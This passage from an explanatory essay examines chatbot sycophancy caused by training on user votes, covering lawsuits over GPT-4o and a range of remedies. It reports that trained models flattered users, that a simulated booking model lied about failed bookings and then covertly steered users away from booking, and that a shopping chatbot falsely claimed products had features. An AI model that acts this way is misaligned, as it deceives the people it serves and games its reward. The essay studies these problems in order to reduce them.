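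Two other prominent cases began before the update. Fortune (2025) reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, blame GPT-4o's sycophancy, among other things. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released HH. According to *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the family's amended case, their main allegation is now that OpenAI removed suicide-prevention safeguards to increase engagement. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but that admission concerned the April update, and Lines attempted suicide in March. If accurate, these allegations strengthen the evidence that GPT-4o was dangerously agreeable before OpenAI added the new reward, but they provide little evidence about the reward's effect.

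State governments have gone further and alleged intent. The Florida Attorney General (2026) describes sycophancy as a feature designed to draw users into ever deeper conversations. In October 2026, eight more states argued that OpenAI had engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users and continues to add safeguards. The eight states share lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, so the complaints are not independent investigations.

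OpenAI chose to reward user approval and to release HH despite its own experts' doubts, but nothing in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account suggests that anyone there intended the model to flatter users. Training a model for user approval is enough to produce flattery, even if nobody intends it.

Investigators may eventually learn how much of the update's sycophancy came from users' votes. In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Those records could include the weight OpenAI gave to votes and the results of the A/B test.

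## Ways of using votes that reward agreement less

OpenAI still hasn't disclosed how much weight it gave to votes, but weights are among the easiest things for a developer to change. Developers can also filter the votes, penalise agreement, ask different people, or ask users again later. Researchers have tested some of these remedies on real people, some only in simulations, and some not at all.

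### Limiting what votes can decide

Giving votes a small weight in training doesn't remove their biases, but it limits how much the chatbot learns them. Han and colleagues tried different weights on hearts for Meta's chatbot. The version with a weight of 0.3 kept saying goodbye, and they preferred the one with a weight of 0.1, which didn't and lost little helpfulness. They found that comparing several weights was an effective way to avoid over-optimizing for hearts. Such a comparison catches only the problems a developer measures, and theirs didn't measure undeserved agreement.

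A small weight on votes also gives gameable users some protection. However rare such users are, training favours a harmful answer to one of them only if the answer gains more from votes than it loses on all the other rewards. But the other rewards may not penalise the harmful answer. Scores from the Anthropic reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested barely depended on whether an answer could distort the user's judgement. If the main reward is like that, even a small weight on votes could be enough to favour the harmful answer.

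Han and colleagues also propose, but have not tested, rewarding hearts only when an answer scores high on helpfulness. One simple version is

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{hearts}}(y) & \text{if } r_{\text{help}}(y) \ge c\\[2pt] R_{\text{low}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the minimum helpfulness score and $R_{\text{low}}$ is a fixed low reward. They expect this to allow a goodbye at the end of a chat but not in the middle of one.

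The choice of $c$ can decide which reply wins. In the earlier invented example, the critical reply to the short story got 8 points on the main reward and 4 on votes, while the congratulatory reply got 6 and 9. If $c$ is 7, only the critical reply qualifies, so it wins despite its lower vote score. If $c$ is 5, both qualify and the congratulatory reply wins on votes. A fixed threshold is also hard to set, because a score of 7 could be excellent for one prompt and mediocre for another. It may be better to require a score close to that of the best candidate for the same prompt.

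Nie and colleagues use predicted thumbs-up only to help choose training examples. They also compare accepted and rejected answers for features such as length, emojis and stock phrases, so that they can intervene before training exaggerates a feature that the selection favours. A developer could also check for undeserved agreement, although it is much harder to count than emojis.

### Filtering votes and adding safety data

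A developer can also filter out votes for bad answers before training. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review their simulated conversations before each round of training and remove the harmful ones. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In another version, they kept the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best, and combining versions didn't reliably combine their benefits.

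In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. This was the best-rated behaviour that the judge let through. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained.

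Han and colleagues at Meta tried a simpler filter, using a small safety classifier to remove examples that taught the reward model to give correct refusals lower scores. The improvement was marginal, and they went back to relying on a separate safety reward. Undeserved agreement is probably even harder to filter out, since AI graders often disagree about which of two answers is more validating.

Williams and colleagues also mixed in examples from two public safety datasets. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy was working. One of the datasets was HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers leaned towards agreeable answers, so it may have been a poor choice for this purpose. All these results come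 from simulated users, and real votes might be easier to clean up.

### Penalising agreement

A more direct remedy is to subtract points for endorsing a false belief. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from making such endorsements more common. For prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, the corrected reward is

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

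$A$ is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if not. As before, $\eta$ is the strength of training. $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\eta r}$ over the starting model's endorsing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its other answers. If endorsing answers always score one point higher and $\eta$ is 1, the penalty is one point. A model that endorsed the false belief 20% of the time before training would still do so 20% of the time afterwards, instead of the 40% it would reach without the penalty. If corrections already score higher, the penalty is zero.

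Shapira and colleagues prove that this keeps the model as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would have produced. It prevents an increase in sycophancy but doesn't remove any that was already there. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts, which holds endorsement steady only on average. They did not train a model with either version, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty made the selected answers less sycophantic.

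To apply the penalty, a developer has to know when the user is wrong. Suppose 80 of every 100 users who state a belief are right, and a classifier labels 10% of beliefs incorrectly. It will flag 18 of the 20 false beliefs but also 8 of the 80 true ones, so nearly a third of the users whose prompts trigger the penalty are right. If the model used to agree with these correct users 90% of the time, a one-point penalty lowers that to about 77%. This is a serious drawback because Chatbot Arena users strongly disliked answers that disputed their valid claims.

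The model may also learn to exploit the agreement detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief through omission. For many stories and quarrels, nobody can say whether the user's belief is false. This makes the penalty hardest to apply in the cases where votes are least reliable.

Another approach tries to remove the taste for agreement from inside the reward model. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, average these lists over answers with an unwanted feature and subtract the average over answers without it. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction $p$, which they delete:

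$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

This reduced reward models' biases about length, hedged wording and answer order without noticeably harming their general accuracy, but it did not work reliably for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues suggest that such complex biases are mixed up with real signs of quality, so removing one direction may only redirect the bias. Reducing the bias against hedging could still help a little, because the reward models they tested gave correct answers lower scores for expressing uncertainty, and a candid opinion of a story often needs to express some.

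*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) instead makes the reward a weighted sum of named behaviours, so developers can see what each one contributes. The weights came from choices that Google's Gemma model made, guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Sycophancy got a positive weight, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. The remedy is to allow only zero or negative weights for undesirable behaviours. In the earlier formula for a thumbs-up, this would force the weight on endorsement, $b$, to zero or below.

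If the data favour agreement, the weight will usually end up at zero, so agreement itself won't change the reward. Other behaviours that often accompany agreement, such as warmth, could then get some of the credit instead. Still, this seems a sensible precaution for votes, because it keeps their information about other qualities and doesn't require judging whether each user's claim is correct during training.

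### Asking different people

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend changing the ratings themselves. A more representative group of annotators might favour undeserved agreement less than people who choose whether to vote. The main evidence is that Community Alignment annotators and Chatbot Arena visitors differed on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. But the two groups saw different conversations, so recruiting other people might not have the same effect on a developer's own data.

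They also advise developers to sort preference data by the validity of the user's claims, the user's openness to criticism and the subject, and to rebalance it before training. If most of the claims in a dataset are valid, the data can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general. They infer this from their measurements of preference data and don't report a training run that tests it.

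Rebalancing can't correct biased choices. If people reward agreement with invalid moral claims, giving those choices more weight will teach the model to agree more often when it shouldn't. A developer would do better to send such conversations to annotators and use votes only for subjects where users can check the answer. This brings back some of the cost and delay that votes were supposed to avoid, and annotators may not know enough about a user's situation, such as a troubled marriage, to judge it well either.

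AI judges would be cheaper, but they can have the same bias. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using an AI judge's scores. They picked 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, scoring guides that emphasised these values led to undeserved agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than guides that played them down. Emphasising randomly picked values sometimes increased undeserved agreement and sometimes reduced it. The 2.95-point increase is modest, given that the values were chosen to produce it, but a developer who replaced votes with an AI judge would still need to check what its scoring guide rewards.

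### Asking later

Users normally vote before they know how an answer has turned out. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight but did not say how it would measure it. How often users return would be a poor measure, because Slingshot's simulations suggest that agreement can also increase it. Han and colleagues say that such long-term outcomes are much harder than hearts to predict from individual answers.

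Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, suggest simulating the consequences before asking for a rating. They compare

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\big[U(s)\big] \qquad\text{with}\qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U(s)\big]$$

where $s$ is the state of the world and $U(s)$ is how well things turn out for the user in that state. An immediate rating uses $b$, the user's beliefs after talking to the chatbot, so the chatbot can raise it by making the user too optimistic. A hindsight rating uses $P$, which comes from a simulation that doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the user about it.

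The experiment used chatbots that advised shoppers, whose choices are easy to score. An unsuitable purchase counted as −1, no purchase as 0, and the cheapest suitable product as 1. Another language model played the shopper during training. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose while the value of their decisions fell below zero. In one case, this chatbot falsely said that two products had the 8K screen the shopper needed, while the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that none did.

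The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the item they bought met their assigned requirement. They could then return the item.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
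| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Votes cast right after the chat would barely have differed between the two chatbots, although one gave far better advice. The training method affected agreement less than it affected the quality of advice. On a standard measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 68.5%. Training on immediate ratings raised this to 70.0%, and training with hindsight lowered it to 66.7%.

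Shopping also suits the method unusually well, because researchers can reveal plain facts such as whether a television has an 8K screen. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried collecting ratings later in everyday use. Eight people installed a browser extension that prompted them to rate conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and prompted them again when they opened an email on a similar subject, on average 44 hours later.

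Participants rated 71 conversations both times, lowering their trust rating for 32 and raising it for 8. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy until one of them pointed out that it had been repealed. Only trust, of the five ratings, changed significantly, and only narrowly ($p = 0.045$). Five independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 21% of the time. Most conversations were about homework and few concerned relationships, so the study is better evidence that asking later is feasible than that it would correct votes on personal matters.

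Sharma and colleagues' findings suggest that delaying the rating often wouldn't help. Claude users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them and went on approving of the conversations, so they would still have approved if asked later. The users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted are a better case for a delayed rating.

Asking users to vote later helps only if enough of them notice the error in the meantime. They probably will for recipes, purchases and code, but less often for a false belief about a partner. Simulated hindsight doesn't depend on the user discovering the error, but someone still has to know the truth about the partner to simulate the outcome.

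### Estimating the users' bias

If developers could measure users' bias, they could subtract it from the votes. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that this can be impossible from behaviour alone. They model a user who repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which succeeds with an unknown probability $\mu$. The user sees a real success as a success with probability $u$, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability $v$. The option then appears to succeed with probability

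$$\nu = u\,\mu + v\,(1-\mu)$$

If $\mu$ is 50%, $u$ is 1 and $v$ is 0.4, the option seems to succeed 70% of the time. The user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option does succeed 70% of the time, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell the two users apart, even with unlimited data.

The proof is about choices, but the same arithmetic applies to a user who gives a thumbs-up whenever an answer seems successful. A 70% approval rate could come from good answers or forgiving users. The proof assumes that the observer never sees the real outcomes, so it doesn't rule out a correction when a developer can check answers independently.

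Biechy and colleagues also study confirmation bias, in which users are more likely to dismiss a failure the more they already trust an option. They prove that, under certain conditions, an observer can detect this bias by making an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon abandons the option, while a sufficiently biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to tell the two apart. The test can fail for the fixed bias described above, and it remains unknown whether confirmation bias can be identified without intervening.

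Nobody has tried these tests on human users. Biechy and colleagues point out that 16 failures in a row would drive people away, and that developers should never fabricate outcomes. They would limit experiments to low-stakes settings, with consenting participants and counter-evidence that people can verify. A chatbot developer could run a milder test by randomly varying how strongly equally accurate answers endorse the user and measuring the effect on votes. Someone would still have to judge which answers were equally accurate.

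*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) proposes a method that uses no human ratings. It adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method from survey research. Several AI responses each include an answer and a prediction of how the others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. If the predictions already include some copying of the user's view, copying it earns a smaller reward. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, answering honestly earns a higher reward than following the user. But the method needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it suits a factual question better than a request for feedback on a story.

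### Whether overriding votes is paternalistic

Any remedy that discounts votes for agreement lets a developer overrule what users say they like. Han and colleagues argue that the people who use a model should set its aims, and a developer has no special authority to judge whether a quarrel was someone's own fault. Some users also have reasons for wanting affirmation. Someone who shares a story for encouragement, for example, may already know that it has flaws. Noshin and colleagues quote a Reddit user who identified as a mental health professional and defended ChatGPT's affirming style, though another user disagreed.

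One reply is that training on a vote also changes the answers that other people get, including people who want criticism or whom flattery could harm. A developer who declines to train on a vote takes nothing away from the person who cast it. OpenAI made a related point after the GPT-4o update, when it accepted that it was responsible for interpreting feedback correctly.

Users' later judgements may also conflict with their votes. In the shopping experiment, people rated the misleading chatbot highly until they learned what they had bought. Giving more weight to the rating they gave afterwards still lets users decide. Penalising agreement is more open to the charge of paternalism, especially when the penalty depends on a developer's view of a contested moral question. The charge also has some merit when users still approve after seeing the consequences.

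OpenAI's other answer was to give users more control, including a choice of personalities. This seems fairer than inferring from scattered votes that everyone wants the same style, and it lets users ask openly for encouragement. But personalisation has risks too. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile directly before a question made undeserved agreement about seven percentage points more common. A developer who offers a supportive personality would therefore need to test whether it also agrees more often with users who are wrong.
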